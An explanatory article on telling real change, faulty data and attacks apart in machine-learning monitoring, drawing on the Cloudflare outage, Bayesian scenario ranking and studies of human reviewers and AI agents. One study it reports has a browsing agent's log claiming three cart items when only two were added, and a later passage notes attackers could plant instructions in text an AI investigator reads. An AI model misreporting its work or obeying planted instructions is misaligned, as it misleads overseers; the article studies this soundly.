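A fault can also look like an attack to people who deal with attacks every day. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from hostile traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. The model relies on a file that lists its features, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes to keep the model up to date with new bots.

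Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the outage on the day it happened. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database so that users could see previously hidden details of its tables. The query that built the feature file selected a table's columns by the table's name but did not specify the database. After the change, it also returned the same columns from a second database, which more than doubled the number of rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handles customers' traffic had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

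| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31–11:35 | An automated test detects the problem, staff start to investigate and open an incident call |
| 11:32–13:05 | Staff investigate high traffic and errors in Workers KV, a storage service, and try to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts |
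| 13:05 | Workers KV and the login service Access bypass the failing software, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old version |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files, and a test with the old file succeeds |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place across the network and the main impact ends |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

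(The text of the account puts the first serious failures at 11:20, eight minutes earlier than its timeline.)

The first of several clues pointing to an attack was that the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because engineers were gradually changing permissions on the many machines that ran the database. Every five minutes, a query ran on one part of the system and produced a file that went to the whole network. The file was bad if that part already had the new permissions, and good otherwise. Once every machine had the new permissions, all the files were bad and the failures became constant.

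Cloudflare's status page, which tells customers about outages, also went down. The company hosts it entirely outside its own network, so an internal fault should not have affected it. Some staff therefore suspected an attack on both the network and the page. In the internal chat, they worried that this was the next in a recent series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. The status page's failure turned out to be a coincidence.

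The suspicion was reasonable at the time. Suppose staff had put the chance of an attack at 30% before they heard that the status page had failed. If status pages fail in 10% of attacks but only 1% of internal faults, the news would have raised that chance to 81%. But status pages may also fail in ordinary outages, for instance because many worried customers load them at once. If that happened in 5% of internal faults, the chance would have risen only to 46%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on how often status pages fail during internal faults, which few teams have measured.

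The on-and-off pattern also made it hard to judge whether remedies worked. Anyone who redirected traffic just before a good file arrived would have seen the network recover and could have credited the redirection. In hindsight, the five-minute rhythm was a clue to the real cause, because it matched the schedule for producing the feature file. But an attacker can also strike at regular intervals, so the rhythm alone would not have ruled out an attack.

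Staff found the decisive evidence inside the system. They traced the errors to the Bot Management software and its oversized file, and the software recovered when they tried an earlier version of the file. Restoring an old configuration file would not have stopped hostile traffic. The permission change then explained why the file had grown and why good and bad versions had alternated. Cloudflare does not say what first drew attention to the file, so readers cannot tell from its account which check would have found the cause sooner. Staff became confident about the file a little over two hours after the investigation began, and ended the main impact less than an hour later.

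For Cloudflare customers on an older version of the software, requests did not fail, but the model gave them all a score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors. To a reviewer at one of those companies, the data would have looked like a sudden surge in bots, although the visitors had not changed.

A fault can also make a later attack easier. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations to ask after the Cloudflare outage, including what emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them and whether anyone planned to undo them. A website that bypassed Cloudflare to stay online may have lost its protection against bots. Strange traffic there on the same afternoon could have been a real attack, even though a fault caused the outage.

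## Context: the outside information that separates the causes

In their survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues define context as any information beyond a model's features, predictions and labels. The same item can therefore be context for one model and an input to another.

| Item | Context for the churn model? | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Yes, it records changes to software, not customers | The model takes the software version as a feature |
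| Marketing calendar | Yes | The team has added "campaign running" as a feature |
| Customer's phone call | Yes, if the customer complains about a strange offer | The customer calls to cancel, which is the label itself |
| Another model's output | Yes, for example if its scores shifted on the same day | The churn model takes that output as an input |

Suppose the shop has a second model that uses the churn score to choose discounts, and a third that forecasts demand. The score is a prediction for the churn model, an input for the discount model, and context for the demand model. A team may also deliberately leave information out of a model and use it as context, for example by excluding gender from the features but still comparing error rates for men and women.

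When labels are late, a team may ask an expert to judge a few cases. Leest and colleagues count these judgements as context because they come from outside the usual flow of labels, but they are a borderline example because they are otherwise labels.

Information that meets the definition helps to separate two causes only if it would probably look different under each. The shop's marketing calendar can help a reviewer tell a campaign from a failed join, but not a failed join from a rival's sale.

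### A framework for sorting context

Leest and colleagues' Contextual System-Aspect-Representation framework sorts each use of context along three dimensions. It draws on 94 studies, which are not the same 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed.

| Dimension | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which part is it about? | The natural system (customers and their surroundings) or the technical system (pipeline, model and the application that uses the predictions) |
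| Aspect | What does it describe? | A current state, a structure or an expected property |
| Representation | How did someone record it? | Formally (numbers, probabilities, logical rules) or informally (diagrams, notes) |

One example is the fact that a customer cannot be active for more than 168 hours a week. It concerns customers, describes an expected property and is written as a logical rule. The form determines who can use the information. Software can apply a rule automatically, but a person has to read a note about next month's campaign. Formal representations appear in 78 of the studies and informal ones in 26, with some studies using both.

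Twenty combinations of the three dimensions appear in at least three studies each. The table gives eight of them in plain words.

| Kind of context | Example for the churn model | Monitoring task | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer segments | Customers aged 18 to 25 | Find which group changed | 13 |
| Rules about customers | At most 168 active hours a week | Catch impossible values | 11 |
| Outside measurements | Calendar of public holidays | Explain drift, or silence alerts about known harmless drift | 10 |
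| Condition of the model | Time since the last retraining | Spot an out-of-date model | 8 |
| Written scenarios | A rival plans a campaign next quarter | Give engineers a list of possible causes | 6 |
| Limits on decisions | Offers go to at most 10% of customers | Catch harmful decisions | 5 |
| Notices of technical changes | A message that a source table will change | Anticipate data faults | 4 |
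| Record of data flow | The tables behind the page-visit feature | Trace a data fault to its source | 3 |

Leest and colleagues show how several of these work together in an invented investigation. A shop's retention offers rise by 22% in a week, and the marketing team cannot explain why. The churn labels are still a month away, so the engineers proceed as follows:

1. They check the model. It finished retraining four days earlier, so it should be up to date, but the average customer activity in its inputs has fallen.
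2. They check the surroundings. The age mix is unchanged and there were no public holidays. A rival's campaign would mainly affect certain segments, such as young adults, but activity has fallen in all of them.
3. They trace the activity feature back to a table of customer sessions. A Slack message had announced that new tracking software would record session length in a new field. The old field is now empty for about 35% of events, and the pipeline discards sessions without a length.
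4. They run the calculation on data from before the update. Activity, churn scores and offers return to normal.

The fourth step makes a fault in the calculation or the retrained model less likely, but it doesn't rule out a real loss of interest after the update, because old data would show normal activity in that case too. A better test would be to recalculate this week's activity from the new field. If activity returned to normal, the missing lengths would explain the whole fall. If only half the fall disappeared, the engineers would have to look for a second cause.

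The second step also relies on an assumption, because a rival's offer to everyone could lower activity in every segment. But the clue can still be useful. A team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups saw its predictions shift in all subgroups, though in different ways, and took this as an early sign of an internal fault. The cause was an outage in an upstream system.

The change notice and the record of data flow helped most in solving the invented case, yet they are among the least studied kinds of context in the table. The counts reflect how much researchers have written about each kind, not how much it helps reviewers. Leest and colleagues have not tested whether the framework makes diagnoses better or faster.

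Surprisingly, the natural system can also include parts of the machine. If a robot's drive wheel breaks and slips, the framework places the event in the natural system, because it changes the motion that the robot's sensors record. The verdict would be "real change", since the records are correct. A broken speed sensor on the same wheel would be a data fault.

Companies record much less context about the outside world than researchers recommend. None of the 37 focus group participants used probabilistic scenarios, written playbooks or causal graphs of customer behaviour in production. Two of the seven groups had graphs of how data moved through their pipelines, and one used its graph to find the filter that had shrunk its sample. In five groups, some of the knowledge of what correct output looks like was unwritten, and a team might learn of a fault from "an angry phone call".

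### Scenarios written in advance

An engineer on call at night cannot ask the marketing department what it expects from a campaign, but can read an entry recorded beforehand. Leest and colleagues proposed a format for such entries in 2024. Engineers interview experts across the company about events that could make the model perform badly, and look for past events that did. Each entry names the model and its version, describes the event and rates it as rare, moderately likely or common. It also gives the expected effect on the model's features and, if the expert wishes, a response.

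The expert states the effect as an estimate with a spread. For example, when predicting an average customer age of 18, the expert might give a spread of 1 year if confident and 5 years if less sure.

When a drift alert fires, the software ranks the scenarios with Bayes' rule:

P(M | D) = P(M) × P(D | M) / Σ P(M′) × P(D | M′)

Here M is a scenario and D is the new data. The prior, P(M), is the scenario's probability before anyone sees the data. The likelihood, P(D | M), measures how well the scenario predicts the data, averaged over the expert's uncertainty. The result, P(M | D), is the posterior probability. The sum in the denominator covers every scenario M′ on the list and makes the posteriors add up to 100%. (The paper's own formula leaves it out.)

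Suppose younger customers' average page visits fall by 30%. The shop's experts have rated three possible causes, with a campaign for older shoppers as common, a rival's sale as moderately likely and a failed data join as rare. These ratings score 3, 2 and 1, and dividing each score by their total gives prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

| Scenario | Prior | Predicted change (spread) | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
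|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for older shoppers | 50% | −10% (10 points) | 0.0054 | 0.0027 | 16% |
| Rival's sale | 33% | −25% (10 points) | 0.0352 | 0.0117 | 71% |
| Failed join | 17% | −50% (20 points) | 0.0121 | 0.0020 | 12% |

Each likelihood is the height of a normal curve at −30%, with a spread that also covers chance variation in the batch. The sale ranks first, even though campaigns are more common, because a campaign should have caused a much smaller fall. With equal priors, the method's default, the probability of the failed join would rise from 12% to 23%.

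An overconfident estimate can make the ranking wrong. If the expert had predicted a 20% fall for the sale with a spread of 2 points, the sale's posterior would be below 0.01%. With a spread of 10 points, it would be 63%. In Leest and colleagues' simulations, the method could still identify the right scenario from a poor estimate if the expert had given a wide enough spread.

The published method uses only the features at this stage, but a reviewer can add outside evidence with the same rule. Suppose a check of the rival's website would find a real sale 90% of the time, and the reviewer finds none. The reviewer then finds failed joins in the pipeline's log. If a failed join caused the fall, it would appear in the log 95% of the time. Otherwise, failed joins would appear in the log in 5% of weeks.

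| Scenario | From the features | After finding no sale | After also finding failed joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for older shoppers | 16% | 46% | 6% |
| Rival's sale | 71% | 20% | 3% |
| Failed join | 12% | 34% | 91% |

Two quick checks have moved the failed join from last place to first.

The method can also trigger the response for the top scenario automatically if its Bayes factor passes a threshold, which was 5 in the simulations. The Bayes factor is the scenario's likelihood divided by that of a reference model of unchanged data. If ordinary weeks vary around zero with a spread of 10 points, the Bayes factor is 79 for the sale, 27 for the failed join and 12 for the campaign. All three pass because a 30% fall is much more likely under each of them than under "no change", so the threshold would not prevent retraining on faulty data.

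Leest and colleagues tested the method only on simulated scenarios and leave open whether real experts can give good enough estimates. The simpler of their two ways to calculate likelihoods treats features as nearly unrelated, so it would count page visits and time on the site as separate evidence.

### Tracing a change through a causal map

In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues propose a diagram showing which variables in a system determine which others. A variable can change because its causes have changed or because its relation to them has changed.

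Suppose 30% of the shop's customers are young and open 5 pages a week, while the others open 10. The average is 8.5. A month later it is 7.5. If young customers now make up 50% of the total and each group behaves as before, the change in age mix explains the whole fall. If the mix is unchanged but young customers now open only about 1.7 pages, the relation between age and page visits has changed. The reviewer has to find out why. Possible causes include a rival's offer and a data join that fails for young customers.

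When both have changed, Shapley values can divide the fall between them. This method changes one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect. Suppose the young share rises to 50% and young customers open 3 pages instead of 5, so the average falls by 2 pages to 6.5. The new mix lowers the average by 1.0 page if it changes first and 1.4 if it changes second, so its share of the fall is 1.2 pages. The young customers' behaviour accounts for the other 0.8. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to attribute a change in a model's average prediction to particular subgroups, which could help a bank explain a change in its loan approval rate.

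The map has separate views for the whole system, for each of its parts and for the surroundings. A reviewer goes through them in order:

1. *Which part changed?* The first view contains only the output of each part, namely the features, the churn scores and the decisions about whom to contact. If more customers get offers while the scores are stable, the alert goes to the team that sets the decision rules. If the features have changed, the reviewer looks at the pipeline.
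2. *Which component changed?* The pipeline view includes conditions such as the age of the data and the number of parsing errors. If one of these explains the change, the search ends. If the change starts in an internal table and no recorded condition explains it, an engineer has to investigate by hand. If it is already present in the first table that the pipeline produces, the cause may lie outside.
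3. *Did the surroundings change?* If a fall in service quality explains the lower activity, the change is real and the team has to judge whether it will last. If no factor on the map explains it, the result is "cannot determine".

The third result corresponds to the verdict "undetermined", so the method does not force a guess. However, its explanations depend on the accuracy of the map. Suppose a browser update blocks the shop's tracking script, and the map has no variable for the script. The second step would find no fault in the pipeline, and if service quality happened to fall in the same week, the third step might wrongly identify that fall as the cause.

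Leest and colleagues have not yet evaluated the maps. The full method needs a trail from each raw record to the decision it influenced, but current tools mostly trace whole tables or columns. Where such a trail would require too many resources, they suggest tracking summary statistics at each point on the map, which would presumably locate changes less precisely.

### Keeping the record up to date

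Scenarios and maps are useful only while they are accurate. Leest and colleagues describe knowledge about models as scattered across Slack threads, outdated documents and individual engineers' memories, so a curator has to collect it. Software can do some of this, such as forwarding announcements about source tables or drawing the data flow from the pipeline's code, but the curator still has to ask people about marketing plans and competitors.

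An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Campaign for customers over 50 |
| Expected effect | Page visits by customers under 25 fall by about 10% |
| Applies to | Page-visit feature, version 3 |
| Dates of the event | 3–17 March |
| Date of the entry | 12 February |
| Owner | Marketing analyst |
| Retire or renew by | 31 March |

The date of the entry shows whether someone predicted the effect or explained it afterwards. A prediction is stronger evidence, because after an alert people search for an event that fits. The version matters because an expected value may be wrong once the team redefines the feature. The owner can tell the reviewer whether the campaign started on time. Without an expiry date, a reviewer might still use the entry to explain falls in page visits long after the campaign ended.

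Leest and colleagues suggest attaching this knowledge to lasting parts of the system, such as features and tables. Current tools often attach it to a single run of the pipeline, so a team that builds a new model from the same features may have to collect it again.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that few gave concrete ways to assign responsibility to people. Some systems in the review store a digital fingerprint of each dataset, configuration and model. A reviewer can then detect an unrecorded change by finding a mismatched fingerprint, rather than having to trust that the deployment log is complete.

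*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) provides some evidence on upkeep from software support. The study followed a team of eight engineers for 17 weeks and 232 support tickets. The team had a runbook, a set of instructions for diagnosing and fixing known problems. An AI assistant, built on a now-outdated model, consulted the runbook and commented on each new ticket. In the second phase, it also suggested improvements to the runbook after each ticket was resolved.

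| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Words in the runbook at the end | 75,662 | 81,858 |

(The text of the study gives 28 updates for all 17 weeks, but its weekly figures add up to 49.)

Runbook updates per ticket fell by more than half after the assistant began to suggest them. The suggestions may still have helped, since a more complete runbook may need fewer updates and the study had no control group. But they clearly did not ensure that updates kept up with the tickets. Engineers made few updates in the busiest weeks and in some quiet ones. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that suggestions cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards updates.

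The runbook grew by a third over the 17 weeks but still had about 11 headings per 1,000 words, so by this rough measure it was no better organised. The assistant had no way to find and remove outdated advice, and some participants proposed regular audits. D'Antonio and Xie recommend treating a runbook like program code by saving its history and having a colleague review every change. One review caught a suggestion to check a log file that did not exist.

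### When context points to the wrong cause

Experienced operators often recognise a fault from its symptoms and check the likely cause first, according to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026). This saves time when the cause is familiar, but it can mislead them when a new cause produces the same symptoms.

Reviewers can also easily find an event that seems to explain an alert. Suppose the marketing calendar lists an event on 40% of days, the deployment log contains a relevant change on 30%, and news about a rival appears on 30%. If these are independent, a reviewer will find at least one plausible explanation on 71% of days, even if none of these events affected the model. The failure of Cloudflare's status page during the company's outage was a coincidence of this kind.

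The same caution applies to the failed joins in the scenario example. If they appeared in half of all other weeks instead of 5%, finding them in the log would raise the probability of that cause to only about 50%, not 91%.

A better approach is to test a prediction that only one explanation makes. If a campaign for older shoppers caused the fall, older shoppers' visits should have risen when the campaign began. If a failed join caused the fall, the raw click log should show normal browsing. The reviewer should also check whether the proposed cause is large enough, since a campaign that usually lowers younger customers' visits by 10% is a poor explanation for a fall of 50%.

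A missing cause is harder to deal with, because the posteriors in a Bayesian comparison add up to 100% even if every scenario on the list is wrong. Suppose page visits by younger customers rise by 30%. All three scenarios predict a fall, yet the campaign gets a posterior of 86%, because it fits less badly than the sale and has the highest prior. The Bayes factor reveals the problem here, because the rise is far less likely under the campaign than under "no change".

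The shop could also add a fourth scenario for "something else", with a prior of 20%, a predicted change of zero and a spread of 50 points. After a 30% rise, this scenario would get a posterior of over 99%. After the original 30% fall, it would get only 9%, and the sale would still lead with 65%. If automated accounts had caused that fall, the comparison would wrongly favor the sale, because it can't distinguish an unlisted cause from a listed one when both produce the same pattern.

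In D'Antonio and Xie's study, a faulty internal library caused an incident that the runbook did not cover. The assistant found a loosely related page on dependency problems, which did not help much. The engineer on call worked out the cause without that page and wrote a new one. A page that matched more closely could have done more harm, because the engineer might have believed it. If every listed explanation fails its checks, the reviewer should record "undetermined" and keep the evidence, so that someone can add the true cause to the list later.

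## How well people and AI agents judge anomalies

The case for leaving the verdict to a human reviewer has four premises:

1. The same data can have different causes.
2. Different causes need different responses.
3. The information that separates the causes lies outside the data.
4. People can get and weigh that information better than software can.

Strong evidence shows that the same data can have different causes. Klymenko proved this for a single stream of sensor readings, and a failed join can look just like customers losing interest. Different causes usually need different responses, but some responses help before anyone knows the cause. For example, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and five kept an older or simpler model to fall back on when the current one failed.

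The information needed to tell real change from noise, faulty data and attack lies outside the model's data, but much of it is stored on computers. Software can read a deployment log or a list of public holidays as easily as a person can.

The case therefore depends on the last premise, which combines a claim about getting information with a claim about weighing it. Getting information may mean phoning the marketing department, and weighing it means working out which explanation it supports. A person could be better than software at one and worse at the other.

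### Alert fatigue

Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had set alerts on every feature and prediction, and they got many false alerts. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said, "You typically ignore most alerts." Some teams silenced alerts altogether, and so could miss real drops in performance. Experienced engineers preferred to go through the alerts themselves, because they knew the system's usual pattern and could learn something about its health even from a false alert.

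That knowledge takes time to acquire. At one large company, new engineers "freak out in the first 2 rotations" of on-call duty because they don't know where to look, so they first shadow a colleague. Five engineers also said that staff turnover undermines data validation, since a successor may not understand why someone chose a particular limit for a feature. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that appears to draw on the same interviews, calls such undocumented knowledge "tribal". If people do judge anomalies better than software, this may be true only of the few who know the system well.

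One company was building a model to filter alerts based on how often engineers had acted on alerts of the same type. This should reduce noise, but if engineers had ignored a type of alert because they were tired, the model would learn to hide it.

Too many false alerts can also end the monitoring. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, mention a trial in which their model reported comments it classed as abusive to the moderators of a Reddit forum. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

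Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took three days or longer. Some complained of alert fatigue, though only a third of participants answered the question about difficulties. When asked what they wanted from better tools, practitioners gave only 7% of their choices to explanations of root causes, compared with 19% to easier setup. Most teams may find causes without much trouble, or they may have more basic problems to solve first.

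The work of reviewing alerts adds up quickly. Suppose a company's monitoring software raises 200 alerts a day. A first look at each takes 3 minutes and settles 160 of them. Each of the other 40 needs 45 minutes of reading logs and asking colleagues.

| Task | Alerts | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Full investigation | 40 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | 2,400 |

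If a reviewer can spend six hours a day on alerts, the company needs seven reviewers on duty. To cover weekends as well, it needs ten reviewers working five days a week, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A company with two reviewers has 720 minutes a day for alerts. First looks would take 600 of these, leaving time to investigate only two of the 40 alerts fully. The other 38 would get a guess or no verdict.

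### What experts add, and when they defer to the model

Kim, Locke and colleagues spent 12 months with a company whose software helps manufacturers track their chemical use (*Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation*, 2024). They worked with eight people there, including managers and environmental scientists, to check anomalies a model had found in customers' records.

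One of their examples supports the claim that people have something to add. A customer records a value of 1.5 on three days in a row and then switches to recording 1.5 once a week. If the software adds up the values by week, the first week comes to 4.5 and looks too high. If it spreads each weekly value over five days, the later days come to 0.3 and look too low. Both anomalies come from how the software groups the data, and an expert might point out that the timing doesn't matter because every entry is 1.5, as it should be.

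But once an expert has stated that rule, an engineer can add it to the software, so experts don't have to review the next such case. The experts also disagreed with one another. Some wanted a weekly summary because daily values varied too much to act on, while others wanted daily values to trace the cause. Kim and colleagues showed both.

The experts had most difficulty with anomalies that no known circumstance explained. When they asked why the model had flagged such a value, the answer might be that such values were rare, which is true of any anomaly and does not identify a cause. Kim and colleagues found that experts tended to accept the model's judgement in these cases, but do not report how often. Relying on a system's output without enough checking is called automation bias. It is especially harmful here because the company had asked people to review the anomalies to catch the model's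 mistakes.

### Do people cope better than a model when the data shift?

People might still be useful if their judgement holds up when the data change. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a test of this on three prediction tasks, with 1,296 online workers per task. Two tasks used court records to predict how a defendant would behave, and the third used a short biography to identify someone's profession. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the model's training data and ten from a different group, for example younger defendants when the model was trained on older ones.

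One sixth of the participants worked without any help from the model. The table compares their accuracy with the model's.

| Task | Model, familiar data | Model, shifted data | People, familiar data | People, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records (ICPSR) | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Court records (COMPAS) | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession from biography | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

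The shift reduced the model's performance more than people's, and people did better on the shifted biographies than on the unshifted ones. But this mostly just narrowed the gap. People's 0.9-point lead on one set of court records was not statistically significant, and the model stayed 8 points ahead on the biographies. People who could see the model's predictions also did not significantly outperform it on shifted data in any task.

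In some conditions, participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it didn't make them more accurate. In the court tasks, they were more likely to name age and race as important, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

These results are a weak guide to how well experienced reviewers would perform. The participants were not experts, and they had no logs to read and nobody to call. The study tested only how well people weigh the data they are given, so it leaves open whether they would do better after getting more.

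Evidence is mixed on whether people notice that a model has become less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' court tasks, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions when the data had shifted. On the biographies, they agreed with the model more often after the shift, although it had become less accurate. According to Lai and colleagues, *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also found that people relied on the model more under covariate shift, even though it performed worse.

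A warning that an input is unfamiliar can help people decide whether to trust a model's result. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested health models on unfamiliar data. A model for skin conditions classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The researchers then turned the output of an out-of-distribution detector into a confidence score. Participants who saw this score trusted results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one. But the score doesn't show why an input is unfamiliar. A badly lit photograph and a new disease could both get a low score.

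Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to decide in advance when to trust a model that detects abusive comments. The workers wrote keyword rules, and the software acted on the model's predictions only for comments that contained one of the keywords. When the model was trained on data from the same community, this combination did better than the model or the keywords alone. When the model was trained on other data, the rules improved it because people found some of the areas where it worked, but the keywords alone still did better than the combination.

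*Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) describes a task closer to a reviewer's job. Sixty participants compared sets of images for 10 to 20 minutes and listed up to five sources of the shift between them. The experiment was designed to compare two ways of arranging the images and two workflows. Identifying what changed in the images is only the start of a diagnosis. Participants in these experiments did not have to choose between chance, real change, faulty data and attack as explanations.

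### Confidence without detection

A reviewer also has to know when an investigation is finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar decision with 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks and could read, run and edit the agent's code before handing it over. The software ran some basic checks, and the researchers explained that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

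In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. In one, the code ignored refunds when calculating what a customer owed. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results and missed or failed to fix the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows the main route to a fix.

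| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a check of this kind.)

Most people did check, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. A reviewer of anomalies can make the same mistake by running the drift test again on the same batch. That will confirm that page visits have fallen, but it can't show whether the cause is a failed join or a rival's sale. Comparing the feature with the raw click log could show which it is. Five participants also produced the decisive evidence but did not see what it meant, so getting information and weighing it are separate skills.

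Python skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than others. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern fits the idea that a reviewer needs to know the system under review.

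Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and their confidence barely changed. One participant had begun to suspect a trap, so some of the improvement might not last in ordinary work. The effect of seeing an agent fail may be short-lived too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, and the latter figure comes from only six people.

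Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence was. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when the defect was fixed and 5.8 minutes when it was missed. Repairing the code must account for part of this difference, so requiring every reviewer to spend ten minutes on each alert might achieve little.

The overall rate of 39% should not be applied to other work either, because it ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks and the researchers had planted the defects. A reviewer of anomalies also starts with an alert, whereas these participants had no sign that anything was wrong. They were more like a reviewer who already has a plausible explanation and must decide whether to look further.

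Better presentation may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. One participant believed this, but the cart contained only two of them.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table gives the interface's effects in standard deviations.

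| Outcome | Effect of the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | +0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the person missed an error | +0.85 |

People found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With 12 participants, the estimates for speed, accuracy and confidence are all rough. Still, a reviewer given a neat, step-by-step explanation of an anomaly may likewise judge whether the steps sound sensible and never open the log behind them.

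### The case for an AI investigator

Software could access most of the context in the earlier examples. An AI agent with access to a company's logs, tables and messages could attempt every step of the investigation that Leest and colleagues invented, at any hour and for all 200 alerts. It would not tire of false alerts, and it could test every scenario on a list, while a busy person may stop at the first one that fits.

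The information available can also matter more than whether a person or software judges the anomaly. In Klymenko's tests, a second measurement let the software recognise most drifting sensors. Without it, an expert would have faced the same ambiguity as the software.

Adding a person to a good system can make it worse. Across 106 experiments in a review cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A company that knows its agent is more accurate than its reviewers would need a reason to let the reviewers overrule it.

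Using an agent could also save reviewers time. In the workload example, an agent could do the first look, gather the evidence for the remaining 40 alerts and leave the verdict to a person. Suppose this cuts each full investigation from 45 minutes to 20.

| Arrangement | Minutes a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 2,400 | 6.7 |
| The agent does the first look | 1,800 | 5.0 |
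| The agent also gathers evidence | 800 | 2.2 |
| As above, and people fully investigate 10% of the alerts that the agent dismissed | 1,520 | 4.2 |

The review in the final row takes a lot of reviewers' time, but without it nobody would know how often the agent dismisses a real problem. Even with it, they learn this slowly. If the agent wrongly dismisses 1% of the 160 alerts it closes each day, it makes an average of 1.6 such mistakes a day, and a 10% sample contains one about every six days.

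The strongest reply is that some context isn't written down anywhere, as in most of Leest and colleagues' focus groups. D'Antonio and Xie's AI assistant was little help with an incident that the runbook did not cover. But an agent can message the marketing analyst to ask whether the campaign started on time. Needing information from people doesn't by itself show that a person should give the verdict.

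A second objection is that the agent may depend on the system that has failed. If it takes its evidence from a stale table, it will report that nothing has changed. An attacker could also hide instructions to the agent in text it reads, such as a complaint form. People have similar weaknesses, as the participant who believed the shopping log shows, and fraudsters deceive bank staff as well as customers. The best protection in both cases is a second source of evidence that the fault or the attacker cannot reach, such as the raw click log.

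A company may want a named person to be responsible for deciding whether to block a thousand accounts, even if an agent is better at finding the cause. That is a reason to have a person approve the response, but it isn't evidence that people diagnose anomalies better.

There is therefore little direct evidence that people judge an alert better than AI agents when all its context is on record. That is more plausible when someone knows the deciding fact but hasn't recorded it, when someone has to inspect a machine, or when the reviewer has years of experience with one system. The studies of agents described here measure how well people check an agent's work, so they can't show whether people judge better.

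A fair test would use past incidents whose causes are now certain. It would restore the logs and messages as they were at the time and give them to experienced reviewers, to an agent, and to reviewers working with the agent. All of them would need the same access, including a way to ask colleagues questions, because otherwise the test would mostly measure who had more information. The graders should know the true cause but not who gave each verdict.

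### How to measure a reviewer

A team can run a smaller version of this test on its own reviewers, human or AI, by adding hidden cases with known causes to the normal queue. Some can be replays of old incidents. For others, an engineer can break a join in a copy of the pipeline, or a security colleague can create fake accounts. The surrounding evidence has to match the cause, because a careful reviewer will check the log for the failed join and be misled if it isn't there.

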